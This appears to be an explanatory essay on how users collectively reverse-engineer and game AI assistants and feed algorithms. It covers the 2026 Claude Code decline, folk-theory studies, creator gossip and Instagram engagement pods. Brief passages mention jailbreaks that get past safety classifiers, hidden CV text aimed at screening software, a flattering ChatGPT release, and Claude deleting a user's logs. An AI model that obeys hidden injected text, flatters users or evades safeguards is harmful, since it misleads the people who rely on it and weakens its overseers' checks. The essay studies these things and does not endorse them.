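# How communities of users collectively reverse-engineer and game AI assistants

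## Assistants, feeds and what it means to game them

People who use AI assistants, products such as ChatGPT and Claude that are built around a language model, often work out together how those products behave. Some then use this knowledge to get results the companies did not intend. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) recounts how Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained publicly in April 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, had got worse at complex work. She supported the complaint with an analysis of 6,852 session files. Meanwhile, users on X, GitHub and Reddit were trading anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). By April 20 Anthropic had reversed or repaired three changes to the product. Its post-mortem, *An update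 on recent Claude Code quality reports*, thanked the users who had posted specific, reproducible examples.

### The layers of an assistant

A language model on its own only continues text. Training fixes a very large set of numbers inside it, which the model uses to compute how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Much of an assistant's manner comes from this training, including its tendency to decline certain requests. Several other things also shape a reply, and the Claude Code episode involved three of them.

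A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, which are steps such as opening a file or running a command. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line four days after adding it.

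Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long the model works through a problem before it answers. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. A dialog box told users about the change and how to undo it. Most stayed on medium anyway, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after complaints.

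A model's only record of a conversation is the text that the surrounding software sends it at each turn. On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices. The surrounding software can also choose which model answers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how, when OpenAI launched GPT-5, some ChatGPT users suspected that an invisible model picker was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models.

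Safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they judge dangerous. They had no part in the Claude Code trouble, but they matter for what follows. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a request to Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, is blocked, it goes to an older model and the user gets a notice. Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" that users experience as the model refusing them.

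To someone who sees only the answers, a shallow reply might come from a new length limit, a lower effort setting, a lost history or a different model. It might also be chance, since the same assistant often answers the same question differently. Or only the user may have changed. Axios reports the theory that people get used to what once felt magical and start to notice flaws. The three Claude Code changes reached different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic can inspect every layer, and it still needed more than a week to find the caching bug. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the independent developer Willison (2026) concluded that the models were not to blame and that all three faults lay in the software around them. Few users could have worked that out from the replies.

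There is the same uncertainty about jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an assistant to do something its safeguards exist to prevent. When a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak for Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that coaxing a model past its own refusals does not disable the classifiers, which run independently. Anthropic has an interest in that reading, but it is still true that a person can get past one layer of safeguards and believe they have got past them all.

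### Feeds and tests

A recommendation system is software that decides which posts, videos or products to show each person. Gillespie, in *The Relevance of Algorithms*, describes such systems as comparing one person's preferences with other people's. In outline, the software records what people watch, skip and buy, uses those records to estimate how a person would respond to each item, and puts the items with the highest estimates first.

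The platform would presumably like to know whether the person will be glad to have seen the video, but it cannot observe that, so it relies on proxies. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, borrow from the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg an account of how these proxies build on one another, with a dating app as the example. The app takes input data, such as a user's age and interests, and computes a prediction, such as the chance that a match leads to a date. That prediction is a proxy for the app's supposed goal, a successful relationship, which lies in the future. Users can easily change the input data by entering a different age or clicking on different things. Manipulating the prediction directly is much harder, because users seldom know the formula or all of its inputs.

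An evaluation tests a system on a fixed set of tasks and scores the results by a set rule. Safeguards are usually scored by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past them. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The attack success rate for that technique is therefore below 1%, but this figure doesn't measure how well the safeguards block other techniques.

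Evaluations can miss problems that users notice within days. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression from the 25-word limit. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT in 2025 that flattered its users. The company had no deployment evaluation that tracked flattery, and it went ahead although expert testers had found that the model "felt slightly off". The choice of what to test also matters. The Claude Code faults did not affect Anthropic's API, the direct connection through which programmers reach the same models, so a benchmark run through the API would have shown normal results throughout March and April. Even a well-chosen test becomes less suited to its purpose as users, models and products change, a problem called evaluation drift.

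### Where gaming begins

Gaming a system means getting a result its operator did not intend, by acting on knowledge of how it decides. Sax and Wang similarly define it as strategic attempts to manipulate the inputs to a system, or one's interactions with it, for a better outcome than the system was designed to give.

Using knowledge of how a system works does not by itself count as gaming it. A programmer who has learned to show the assistant the relevant files first gets better code, which is what the company is selling, so this is ordinary skilled use. A shop that rewrites its page titles to follow a search engine's guidelines changes what the system judges, but with the operator's approval. Auditors may type exactly what someone gaming the system would type, but they want the result only as evidence for other people about how the system behaves. An attacker intends to harm the operator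 or someone else, and may game a system in the process. The technique alone therefore does not show which of these a person is doing.

Four cases put some strain on the definition.

A video creator who uploads at seven in the evening because followers are home by then is not gaming the recommendation system. If the creator picks that time after hearing that the system gives extra weight to views in the first hour, they are acting on what they know or believe about the system, but the platform still achieves its aim of showing the video to people who want to watch it. Paying strangers to click during that hour would be gaming, because the clicks would signal an interest that does not exist.

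A student who adds "think carefully" to a prompt is even further from gaming the assistant. Claude Code officially supports a keyword of this sort. Boris Cherny, who heads the product and posts on the programmers' forum Hacker News as bcherny, told users there that "ultrathink" switches on high effort for a single turn. In other products the phrase may or may not help, but the student is openly asking for something the company offers.

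A job applicant who hides text in a CV, perhaps in white letters on a white page, gives the screening software something to read that the recruiter cannot see. This clearly looks like gaming, even though the applicant may be well qualified, in which case the employer gets the suitable candidate it wanted. The definition covers this case only if an operator's intention extends to the grounds of a decision as well as its outcome. That seems the right way to read it, because an employer who shortlists a good candidate on the basis of a hidden instruction has not chosen in the way it meant to.

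Users who share jailbreaks are the hardest to classify. Using a jailbreak is gaming by definition, but someone who shares one may never have used it. Reporting it to Anthropic's programme for security researchers contributes to an audit, while posting it on an open forum equips anyone who reads it, including attackers. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity accounts for this difference with a criterion called discoverability, which is how easily someone who wants the technique can obtain it. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on this criterion and a public one gets the maximum score, so publication alone can raise a jailbreak's severity rating.

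Anthropic concedes that the classifier's safety margin blocks many harmless uses that it would prefer to allow. Someone who slips a harmless debugging question past the classifier has defeated a safeguard, but only to get an answer that the company had no objection to giving. It is unclear whether the operator "intended" that result.

### Who draws the line

Search engines had this problem long before assistants did. In 2011 The New York Times revealed that the website of the American retailer J.C. Penney ranked high in Google's results partly because of links planted on unrelated sites. The company had bought and traded for the links, apparently through an outside firm, according to *J.C. Penney gets busted juicing its Google results* (Weintraub, 2011). Google's software treated links as a sign of relevance, which made them a proxy of the kind described above. Once Google found out, it pushed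 the retailer far down the rankings.

The sociologist Malte Ziewitz did fieldwork among search engine optimisation consultants in Britain, who help clients rank higher in search results, to ask what people mean when they accuse someone of gaming a system. Google publishes guidelines on good and bad techniques, but according to Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, a summary of the study, the consultants often worked in a grey area between the two and had to decide case by case what was acceptable. Ziewitz calls this "ethical work" and treats it as a normal part of dealing with any system that scores and ranks people. Kozlowska adds questions that the guidelines leave open, such as whether trading links is acceptable if paying for them is not, and whether it matters if a struggling small business or a national chain does it.

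In *Interrupting Platforms*, Ziewitz describes the consultants as uninvited guests who have both maintained and subverted Google Search, and who now also offer to improve their clients' standing in chatbots.

If the line between acceptable use and gaming is negotiated, the operator has the most power over where it falls. A search engine has to tell genuine participation from tactical imitation of it, a judgement Gillespie (2017) calls implicitly political. Petre and colleagues are more suspicious of operators. In their study, which Rutgers' *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices* summarises, platforms' rules and punishments seemed to follow commercial interest more than any coherent idea of manipulation. Sax and Wang lend this some support by showing operators selling help with what they warn against. The company behind the FICO score, a widely used American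 credit rating, charges consumers for insight into how different data affect their score. Tinder announced a paid coaching service that would have helped people do better in its matching system, then abandoned it.

Gaming sometimes harms people who are neither the operator nor the player. When the mobile game Pokémon Go switched its map data to OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain, players began adding fictional features to the map on a large scale. *Let's Go, Pikachu* (2025) traces how such gaming can still lead to something useful. Two of the three practices it highlights are carried out by the community, which sets norms and teaches them to newcomers. Defining gaming by the operator's intention is therefore adequate for identifying it, but doesn't settle who is in the right.

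### What a group can find out

In collective reverse-engineering, many users infer how a closed system works by pooling tests, logs and anecdotes. Pooling helps partly because a group sees rare faults more often than one user does. If a fault shows up in 2% of sessions, a user who runs 20 sessions has about a two-in-three chance (0.98 to the power of 20) of never seeing it, and one who does see it will probably put it down to bad luck. Five hundred such users run 10,000 sessions between them and see the fault about 200 times. The caching bug was one such fault, appearing only in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour.

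A group can also compare accounts. Companies often try changes on a fraction of their customers, and nobody can recognise such a test from a single account. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that in April 2026 Anthropic showed about 2% of new sign-ups a pricing page on which the cheaper plan no longer included Claude Code. Outsiders may even be better placed than the company here. Many of Anthropic's staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated internal experiments made the caching bug hard to reproduce.

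Users need dated records to notice a change, and a crowd can keep them more easily than one person can. Ben Vanik did the analysis behind Laurenzo's complaint and published it under a username. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) counted how many files Claude Code read for each file it edited. The ratio fell from 6.6 in early February to 2.0 in the second half of March. Claude had already deleted most of Vanik's logs from January. Forum threads survive accidents like that, and other users can learn from them. One programmer replied to Cherny on Hacker News that they had lost perhaps a day of work to the lower default before they found out about it. Anyone who read the thread could fix the setting in a minute.

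Pooling does much less to identify a cause, so users rely on folk theories, which are informal explanations built from experience and talk. Vanik blamed the quality drop on a change that hid the model's reasoning from view, because the two seemed to coincide. The share of hidden reasoning passed half on March 8, the day complaints surfaced. Cherny answered that the change affected only the display. Vanik's own figures also count against the theory, since the estimated length of the reasoning had fallen by about two-thirds by late February, before any of it was hidden. None of the three faults that Anthropic later admitted had begun by then either. A more likely cause is the new model that arrived on February 9, which sets the length of its own reasoning. Vanik's baseline period ends on February 8, so the comparison may partly be between two different models. The March figures are also weaker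 because Vanik had just gone from running one to three sessions at a time to five to ten or more.

The same analysis examined a rumour that Claude got worse during American business hours. After March 8, the estimated reasoning was 17.7% shorter outside working hours, which contradicts the rumour. Vanik's write-up, which Claude drafted, then used the hourly variation to propose that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load. The highest hourly value, at one in the morning, was based on 13 samples.

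## Folk theories of algorithms and how accurate they are

The proposal that Anthropic rationed reasoning when demand was high is a typical folk theory. Someone saw a pattern in a system they could not inspect and supplied a cause for it. *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017) defines folk theories as "intuitive, informal theories" that people develop to explain the "outcomes, effects, or consequences" of a technology, and that guide how they react to it and use it. The paper deliberately loosens a definition from cognitive science that requires a folk theory to name a cause. Under the looser definition, the tweet behind the paper's title, which says only that algorithms ruin everything, counts even though it names no mechanism.

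A mental model is narrower than a folk theory. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a functional blueprint of how a user thinks a system works. It has to support what-if questions. Someone who believes that Facebook shows people whatever makes it money has a folk theory, but can't use it to work out which of two holiday photos will appear first.

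Taina Bucher's term "algorithmic imaginary" is wider than either. *ChatGPT in the public eye* (Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues, 2024) quotes her definition, which covers what people think algorithms are, how they work and what they should be. Bucher (2016) was especially interested in how algorithms make people feel. A user may know that Facebook keeps records and still find it unsettling when photos of a former partner turn up in the feed. Bucher argued that these reactions also help shape the algorithm, presumably because it learns from what people do next.

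A rumour is a report that people pass on without knowing whether it is true, and it need not explain anything. The claim that Claude got worse during American business hours was a rumour. Adding "because Anthropic runs short of computing power then" makes it a folk theory. It becomes a tested hypothesis only when someone decides which result would count against it and then checks for that result, as in the Claude Code analysis, which compared working hours with the rest of the day.

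### People who did not know about the filter

People can only form theories about a filter if they know it exists. *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the American population in age, gender, race and income. The researchers asked each person to imagine that a friend had posted a public story and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know that Facebook filtered the feed and were certain the story would appear.

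These people attributed missing posts to their own habits rather than to software, thinking they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The researchers then showed them a tool that displayed everything their friends had posted beside the posts Facebook had shown them. Seven discovered that friends they had thought silent had been posting all along. One had concluded from a friend's silence that the two of them weren't close, which gave the paper its title.

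Of the 15 who already knew about the filter, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that with so many posts, something must be selecting them. Only three had learned of it from other people or the news. Those who knew visited Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the rest. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference.

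Eslami and colleagues conclude that people learn little about an algorithm just from seeing its output, and that they have to engage with it actively. Everyone who knew about the filter had used Facebook's settings to adjust the feed, but knowing about the filter may well have led them to adjust the feed, rather than the other way around.

The study's figure has probably been generalized too far. Joho the Blog's notes on a 2017 talk by Karrie Karahalios, one of the researchers, give 38% as the share of people who knew in 2012 that their feeds were curated. That looks like the same 15 people out of 40, rounded up and applied to the public. Larger surveys still suggest that ignorance was common. Gran, Booth and Bucher surveyed a representative sample of Norway's population for *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (2021), and 61% reported little or no awareness of algorithms. Older and less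 educated people reported the least. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not. Both surveys relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, whereas the question about Sarah could identify people who were confident but wrong.

Once people know about an algorithm, many soon try to influence it. Eslami and colleagues wrote to their participants two to six months after the study, and 30 replied. Twenty-one had begun to manipulate what they saw, for example by liking a friend's posts to keep seeing them. A few had started liking their own posts to make them more visible.

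### Which theories people hold, and where they get them

*First I "like" it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) describes ten folk theories collected from 40 Facebook users. Many people thought the feed favoured friends and topics they already engaged with. Others thought Facebook was trying to balance different kinds of friends or posts, and one theory was that the selection was random. Participants who used an interface with "seams", which are visible hints of what the software is doing, formed theories quickly.

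People can also theorise about an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would start ranking posts by relevance instead of by time. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz treat the report as false, since Twitter did not make the change, but the report set off a protest under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. They collected 102,827 English-language tweets from five days, sorted about 10,000 by hand and trained software to sort the rest. Of the hand-sorted tweets, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

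Only 23% of these tweets contained a theory of what the algorithm would do. About 31% of those named a factor the algorithm would use, such as a post's popularity, its relevance to the reader or Twitter's own priorities. The researchers call these theories operational. The rest were abstract, such as the prediction that the algorithm would turn Twitter into Facebook. People with operational theories also tended to complain more specifically, for example about losing live coverage of events. Tweets were limited to 140 characters at the time, so the sample may well understate how much people had worked out.

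In 2018, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues published interviews that give more detail on where these theories come from. They talked to 28 people aged 19 to 25 around an American university and had them arrange cards to show how they thought Facebook, Instagram or Twitter determined who would see their posts. Eighty-nine per cent drew on what they had seen on the platform. Half combined this with outside information, mostly from friends, partners and the press. One participant had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the feed, and felt sure once a boyfriend, who had learned it from a Reddit post, said the same.

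Some theories are more about who is posting than what they post. For *Algorithmic folk theories and identity* (2021), Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues interviewed 15 American TikTok users, who believed that the platform's main feed suppressed content related to race, body size, disability, class, LGBTQ identity and political causes. The researchers named this the Identity Strainer Theory. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the theory through work with Black femme creators, and argues that they are also placed in stereotyped narratives on TikTok. Interviews can't establish whether TikTok did any of this. Testing it would require comparable videos from different people and a record of how widely each one was shown, which an individual creator doesn't have.

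Researchers can reach far more people if they accept less detail. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) asked 3,375 people for metaphors describing the Facebook and Twitter feeds, and used two more samples of about 1,550 and 1,600 people to identify the folk theories behind the metaphors. Metaphors show whether people see a feed as helpful or sinister, but not whether they could predict its behavior.

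### An experiment on prediction

Researchers who study folk theories rarely know whether the theories are right, because they can't see the platform's code either. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* by building the algorithms themselves. They argue that people can predict an algorithm that meets all three conditions in the title, and will fail to predict one that doesn't.

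An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes easily to mind. People easily think of likes, which every post displays, and of rudeness in a political argument. The number of commas is a less obvious idea, as is the time other readers spent on a post, which people can't see.

An algorithm is compact if a person can understand what it does as a single idea, such as "newest first". Few people have a concept for one of the experimental formulas, which subtracted twenty times the number of retweets from the number of likes and divided the result by the number of views.

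An algorithm is aligned if a person who applies the same idea gets the same results. Sorting by date is aligned, but sorting by humour may not be, because people disagree about what is funny. Software that makes many mistakes is not aligned either.

None of the conditions concerns how complicated the software is. People could easily predict the output of a huge neural network that puts posts about food at the top, but readers seldom think of a simple count of first-person pronouns, even though it takes almost no computing.

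The researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each of them one of 25 ranking algorithms, about 50 people per algorithm. Participants first studied a feed of political posts, ordered from the algorithm's highest-ranked to its lowest, and tried to work out the rule. They then practised on ten pairs of new posts, guessing which one the algorithm would rank higher and learning each time whether they were right. Finally, they judged 30 more pairs without feedback and earned ten cents for every correct answer beyond the fifteenth. Random guessing would score 50%.

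| Algorithms | Average correct | Range limit |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 that met all three conditions | 85% | lowest 79.6% |
| The 20 that failed at least one | 54% | highest 61.6% |

The researchers also fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each condition, each pair of conditions and all three together change the odds of a correct answer. Only the coefficient for all three, 1.826, was clearly different from zero. Meeting all three conditions multiplied the odds by about 6.2 (e^1.826), on top of any effects of the conditions singly or in pairs.

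Part of this is true by definition, because if a person and an algorithm apply the same idea and get different results, the person's predictions will be wrong. The more informative finding is that people also failed when the rules were exact and error-free but the idea was obscure or had several parts. The task was also fairly easy, since each pair compared a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, while real feeds often depend on much smaller differences.

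Popowski and colleagues think that ordinary feeds are hard for users to understand mainly because their algorithms lack compactness and alignment. Nearly everyone has heard that platforms reward engagement, and users can see the likes and replies. But a platform combines likes, shares, comments, viewing time and the age of a post using weights it doesn't publish, and may add aims other than engagement, such as advertising. Users end up with a list of factors or just the word "engagement", and can't use either to predict which of two posts will rank higher. Popowski and colleagues point out that explaining the weights in more detail would also help people game the platform. They did not test personalised feeds, or an algorithm that changed while people were learning it.

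Their participants also worked alone. Only eight of the roughly 1,000 people who faced the harder algorithms described the rule well, and a few of these had hit on unusual features such as the share of commas. If they could have told the others, anyone could have checked the idea against the feed in a minute. Sharing theories can therefore spread knowledge of an obscure rule, and Popowski and colleagues expect creators to do this over time through such exchanges, known as algorithmic gossip. Sharing should help much less when a formula has many weighted parts or a system behaves partly at random, because even the right idea then gives poor predictions.

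### Why false theories last

Some participants did well with a wrong theory. One put the shorter post first every time and scored 87%, although the real rule was the formula with likes, retweets and views. In the condition that ranked posts by likes, ranking them by replies gave the same answer for every pair the researchers compared, so anyone who thought replies determined the order would still have been right every time.

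Outside the laboratory, a theory can be useful even if it predicts little. A student from India whom DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed wanted friends at home to see photos of life in America. While searching Instagram for a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, concluded that hashtags were the main factor in how posts were distributed, and began to use them. More people responded, including the ones the student cared about. The researchers call such a theory "good enough". Hashtags may have been a minor factor, but the student had no reason to look further.

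People also form folk theories about much simpler machines. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"* describes a 1986 study of home thermostats. Some people correctly thought the thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Others thought it works like a valve, so that a higher setting heats the room faster. People who believe this turn the dial well past the temperature they want. The room does get warm, so they would have to time the heating at two settings to discover that the higher one isn't faster.

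A folk theory can survive on very little evidence if acting on it takes almost no effort. Eslami and colleagues mention teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed that Facebook favoured posts containing commercial words.

Other theories last because nobody can test them. A creator whose photo does badly can't post it again to the same people on the same day with only the hour changed. Even a clear view of the system's behaviour may not help. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 drivers of semi-autonomous cars, who could watch every manoeuvre as it happened. One, who had driven on empty roads in North Dakota, thought the car needed enough traffic around it to keep going. Another concluded that the car avoided only objects that looked like a cone. The drivers used such theories to decide when to take over, but had no information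 from the manufacturer to check them against.

Vague theories are the hardest to refute. More than 50 participants in the prediction experiment said they added factors to their theory after practice answers contradicted it. One participant thought the ranking had something to do with views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, but did not say how these combined, so almost any ranking would fit the theory.

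Chance slows testing further. People with a completely wrong theory were right 55% of the time on average. Telling a 55% success rate from coin-tossing takes about 780 checked predictions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Someone who posts one video a day and checks one prediction with each would need more than two years, and the platform would probably change its ranking in the meantime. Eight hundred users could gather as much evidence in a day if they all tested the same prediction and reported their failures too.

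People do, however, abandon theories that fail. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues judged 61% of their participants' theories to be malleable, meaning that people readily changed them when new information came up, and 29% to be rigid. The people with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observation of the platform, with little outside influence. This is weak evidence that talking to others makes people more willing to change their theories, since it comes from about eight people. DeVito (2021) adds that platforms keep changing, so users who depend on a theory have to keep re-evaluating it. A community also has more failures to learn from than any one member.

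The objection is right about theories that make definite predictions and can be tested quickly, but users can also abandon a true theory when its predictions fail. A participant in the prediction experiment first thought the feed ranked news above opinion, then gave the idea up. The idea was essentially correct, but the researchers had added enough random errors to the ranking to make it look false. Communities also don't always settle on one theory. Perry and Ammari cite research on Chinese social media users who worked together to push content up the rankings, where conflicting folk theories led to power struggles that weakened the effort. A community is likely to keep the theories that have been useful to its members so far, and these are only loosely related to how the algorithm works.

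### When the platform denies it

Users can also lose confidence in a theory because the company tells them they are wrong. Kelley Cotter calls one form of this "black box gaslighting" in *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (2021), a study of Instagram influencers. The study draws on 17 interviews and on online posts and videos. Shadowbanning means secretly limiting who can see a person's posts. Influencers whose reach collapsed concluded that Instagram was shadowbanning them, and Instagram denied it. Only the company can see its algorithm, so its word carries more weight than a user's. Cotter argues that a platform can exploit that authority to make users doubt what they know and to make their criticism look less credible to others.

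Cotter's argument is about who gets believed, and it doesn't depend on every influencer having been right. A company's denial can be accurate, as it probably was when the head of Claude Code denied that hiding the model's reasoning had caused the product's decline. Users were still right that the product had got worse. The denial addressed only their explanation, but a user who hears only that the explanation is wrong may also stop believing that the product declined.

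Terms like "shadowbanning" add to the confusion. A platform can truthfully say that it hides nobody's posts while ranking some so low that hardly anyone sees them, and a user who calls this shadowbanning will seem mistaken. Users make a stronger case if they describe what changed, and when, without committing to a cause. The Claude Code complaint was backed by thousands of dated session files, which remained useful after its main theory had failed.

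## How creators exchange tactics for recommendation systems

Creators, the people who make videos and posts for an audience, have more reason than other users to share theories about recommendation systems, because a professional YouTuber can lose a month's income by acting on a wrong one. The media researcher Sophie Bishop uses the term "algorithmic gossip" for the theories and strategies about these systems that creators form together and use to stay visible and earn a steady living. For *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (Bishop, 2019), Bishop followed more than 30 British beauty vloggers (video bloggers), each with at least 10,000 subscribers, between 2015 and 2018, and interviewed ten vloggers and nine people who work around them, such as talent agents.

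### How a tactic starts

Creators often start exchanging information when their views fall and they can't tell whether their last video was dull or YouTube changed something. Astrid, a lifestyle vlogger, described asking other YouTubers whether they were having a terrible week too. If they are, Astrid's video probably isn't to blame. The comparison is crude because friends tend to make similar videos for similar audiences, and the start of the school term could hurt them all at once. But it does show whether a problem affects one channel or several, which a creator can't find out alone.

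Creators also form theories about why videos succeed. Melanie, a popular full-time vlogger, began with beauty videos after hearing that they did well on YouTube. Astrid mostly talks about books but sometimes films the contents of a bag or a tour of a room, because those videos get about five times the views. Neither can tell whether YouTube favours the genre or viewers just like it. If enough creators make beauty videos because they believe YouTube favours them, more of the site's successful videos will be beauty videos, and the belief will look better supported than it is.

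Kelley Cotter's study of Instagram influencers, which Bishop summarises, describes this kind of work as "playing the visibility game". Some influencers who believed that Instagram rewards interaction talked a great deal with their followers, while others with the same belief simulated interaction by following accounts strategically or running bots. Bishop criticises Cotter for paying too little attention to how influencers arrive at such theories together.

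Creators' theories about recommendation systems can change what people see even if they are wrong. Some of the 20 creators whom Shim and Jhaver (2025) interviewed for *The Pin of Shame* pinned hostile comments to the top of their comment sections partly because they thought the resulting argument would increase the post's reach.

### Who gets to hear it

Much of the discussion among creators happens in private messages and closed Facebook groups. Melanie belongs to a group of full-time YouTubers and can take any big problem there. Groups for beginners also have entry requirements. London Small YouTubers asks applicants for evidence that they live locally and update a channel regularly, and knowing a member helps. The Internet Creators Guild, a non-profit for professional creators, sent members a "Platform Changelog" of changes that creators had noticed but YouTube hadn't confirmed. Membership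 cost $75 to $500 a year. Lucy, a lifestyle vlogger who was a student when the guild started, never joined and told Bishop that she heard nothing about algorithm changes.

Other gossip is public. In 2016 the vlogger Sophie Eggleton worried on Twitter that she had put quantity before quality. Zoe London, another vlogger, answered that there was "something in the YouTube playbook" about the algorithm rewarding 15 minutes of content a week. London was vaguely recalling the playbook to comfort a friend, but anyone following the conversation could easily remember the figure and act on it.

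Bishop argues that gossip matters most to people who have no better way of challenging a platform. Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger, told viewers that YouTube's algorithms push white, middle-class creators, but she could not prove it. The vloggers who reported good experiences to Bishop did tend to be white and middle class, but ten interviews are too few to show much more than a need to investigate.

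### Tests that depend on fans

Around the start of 2018, many creators suspected that YouTube had begun to filter the subscription box, the page that had until then shown subscribers every new video from the channels they followed. Carly Rowena, a British fitness and fashion vlogger, ran an Instagram poll on whether a recent video had appeared there. Rachel Levin, an American beauty vlogger, asked on Twitter for pictures of subscribers' boxes from noon that day. She received 41 images, some of them irrelevant, and fans in other countries worked out among themselves what noon meant in their time zones.

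Screenshots from subscribers make a poor survey, because only keen fans send them and nobody had collected the same screenshots a month earlier for comparison. But the creators wanted to know whether subscribers still received every video, and a few clear counterexamples are enough to answer that. Bishop found signs of the change in the screenshots sent to Levin, although YouTube never confirmed it. They couldn't show how many subscribers had missed a video or how YouTube chose them. One well-known vlogger told Bishop that YouTube denied such changes even when creators sent screenshots.

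### From gossip to sold expertise

Peers who swap theories usually hedge them and hope to learn something in return, while an expert who sells theories to strangers needs to sound sure. *Algorithmic experts* (Bishop, 2020) studies two Americans in this trade. Matthew Patrick, known as MatPat, ran a consulting business and a YouTube channel, The Game Theorists, which had 11 million subscribers in 2018. Matt Gielen co-wrote a widely noticed 2016 article on reverse-engineering the YouTube algorithm and built a consultancy and a speaking career on it.

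Bishop calls their product algorithmic lore, a mixture of data, assumptions and personal judgement made into a story about how the algorithm works. Gielen, for instance, published a chart of video lengths and views that seemed to show that videos of 10 to 13 minutes do best. The chart didn't show who had made each video or what it was about. If videos in popular genres happen to be about that long, a creator in another genre gains nothing by copying the length. Much of Gielen's data came from a single animation channel. Gielen also recommended yellow for thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise videos, because of how it stimulates the cones in the eye.

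Sellers also have a reason to avoid the most informative tests. MatPat wanted to ask subscribers to unsubscribe and resubscribe, to test whether recent subscriptions count for more. This experiment could have produced evidence against the theory, but MatPat admitted to never having dared to run it, because it risked losing subscribers and damaging the relationship with YouTube.

Both experts presented themselves as knowing things YouTube won't say, but some of what they shared was public. Google's engineers described YouTube's recommendation system in a 2016 conference paper. MatPat said he had dug the paper out of the depths of Google's research site, and another expert told an audience that an anonymous informant had sent it. Much of the experts' advice also matched YouTube's own. Gielen told creators to stick to one topic, and YouTube taught them in its training material that consistency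 is key. MatPat told them to plan videos around the back-to-school season, when advertisers spend more.

Bishop concludes that the experts pose as YouTube's adversaries while teaching creators to comply with it. But they may have repeated YouTube's advice because it was good. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing creators who followed the advice with similar creators who didn't, and neither the experts nor Bishop had such a comparison. The experts also could not help all creators equally. When a woman with a science channel asked one of them how to win back female viewers, who had fallen from half the audience to a tenth, the expert replied that women aren't as interested in science.

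### Engagement pods

Creators can also form engagement pods, groups whose members like and comment on one another's posts so that the recommendation system treats the posts as popular. Computer scientists call this reciprocity abuse, a term from *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018). Digiday's *WTF is an insta pod*, an early explainer, describes pods as private groups of 10 to 15 people who alert each other by direct message.

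Pods grew on Telegram, a messaging service that suits them because it allows very large groups and lets them run their own bots. For *The Pod People* (2020), Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues collected 1.8 million Instagram posts that members had advertised in Telegram pods. Before sharing a link to a post, a member has to like or comment on other members' posts, as the pod's rules require. Bots often check that members have done this and can remove those who haven't. The typical user shared the link about a minute after posting on Instagram.

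The study covered 432 pods and 111,455 Instagram users. The median pod had 156 members and the largest had 17,301. The 25 biggest pods accounted for 54% of the posts. Half the pods lasted less than 0.87 years. Outsiders could easily find pods through a Google search, which turned up curated lists of them.

To see whether pods work, Weerasinghe and colleagues compared the number of comments users received before they first used a pod with the number on their later posts, excluding later posts that seemed to have gone through a pod. The number at least doubled for 70% of users, and rose fivefold on average within that group. Users who put a larger share of their posts through pods also gained more.

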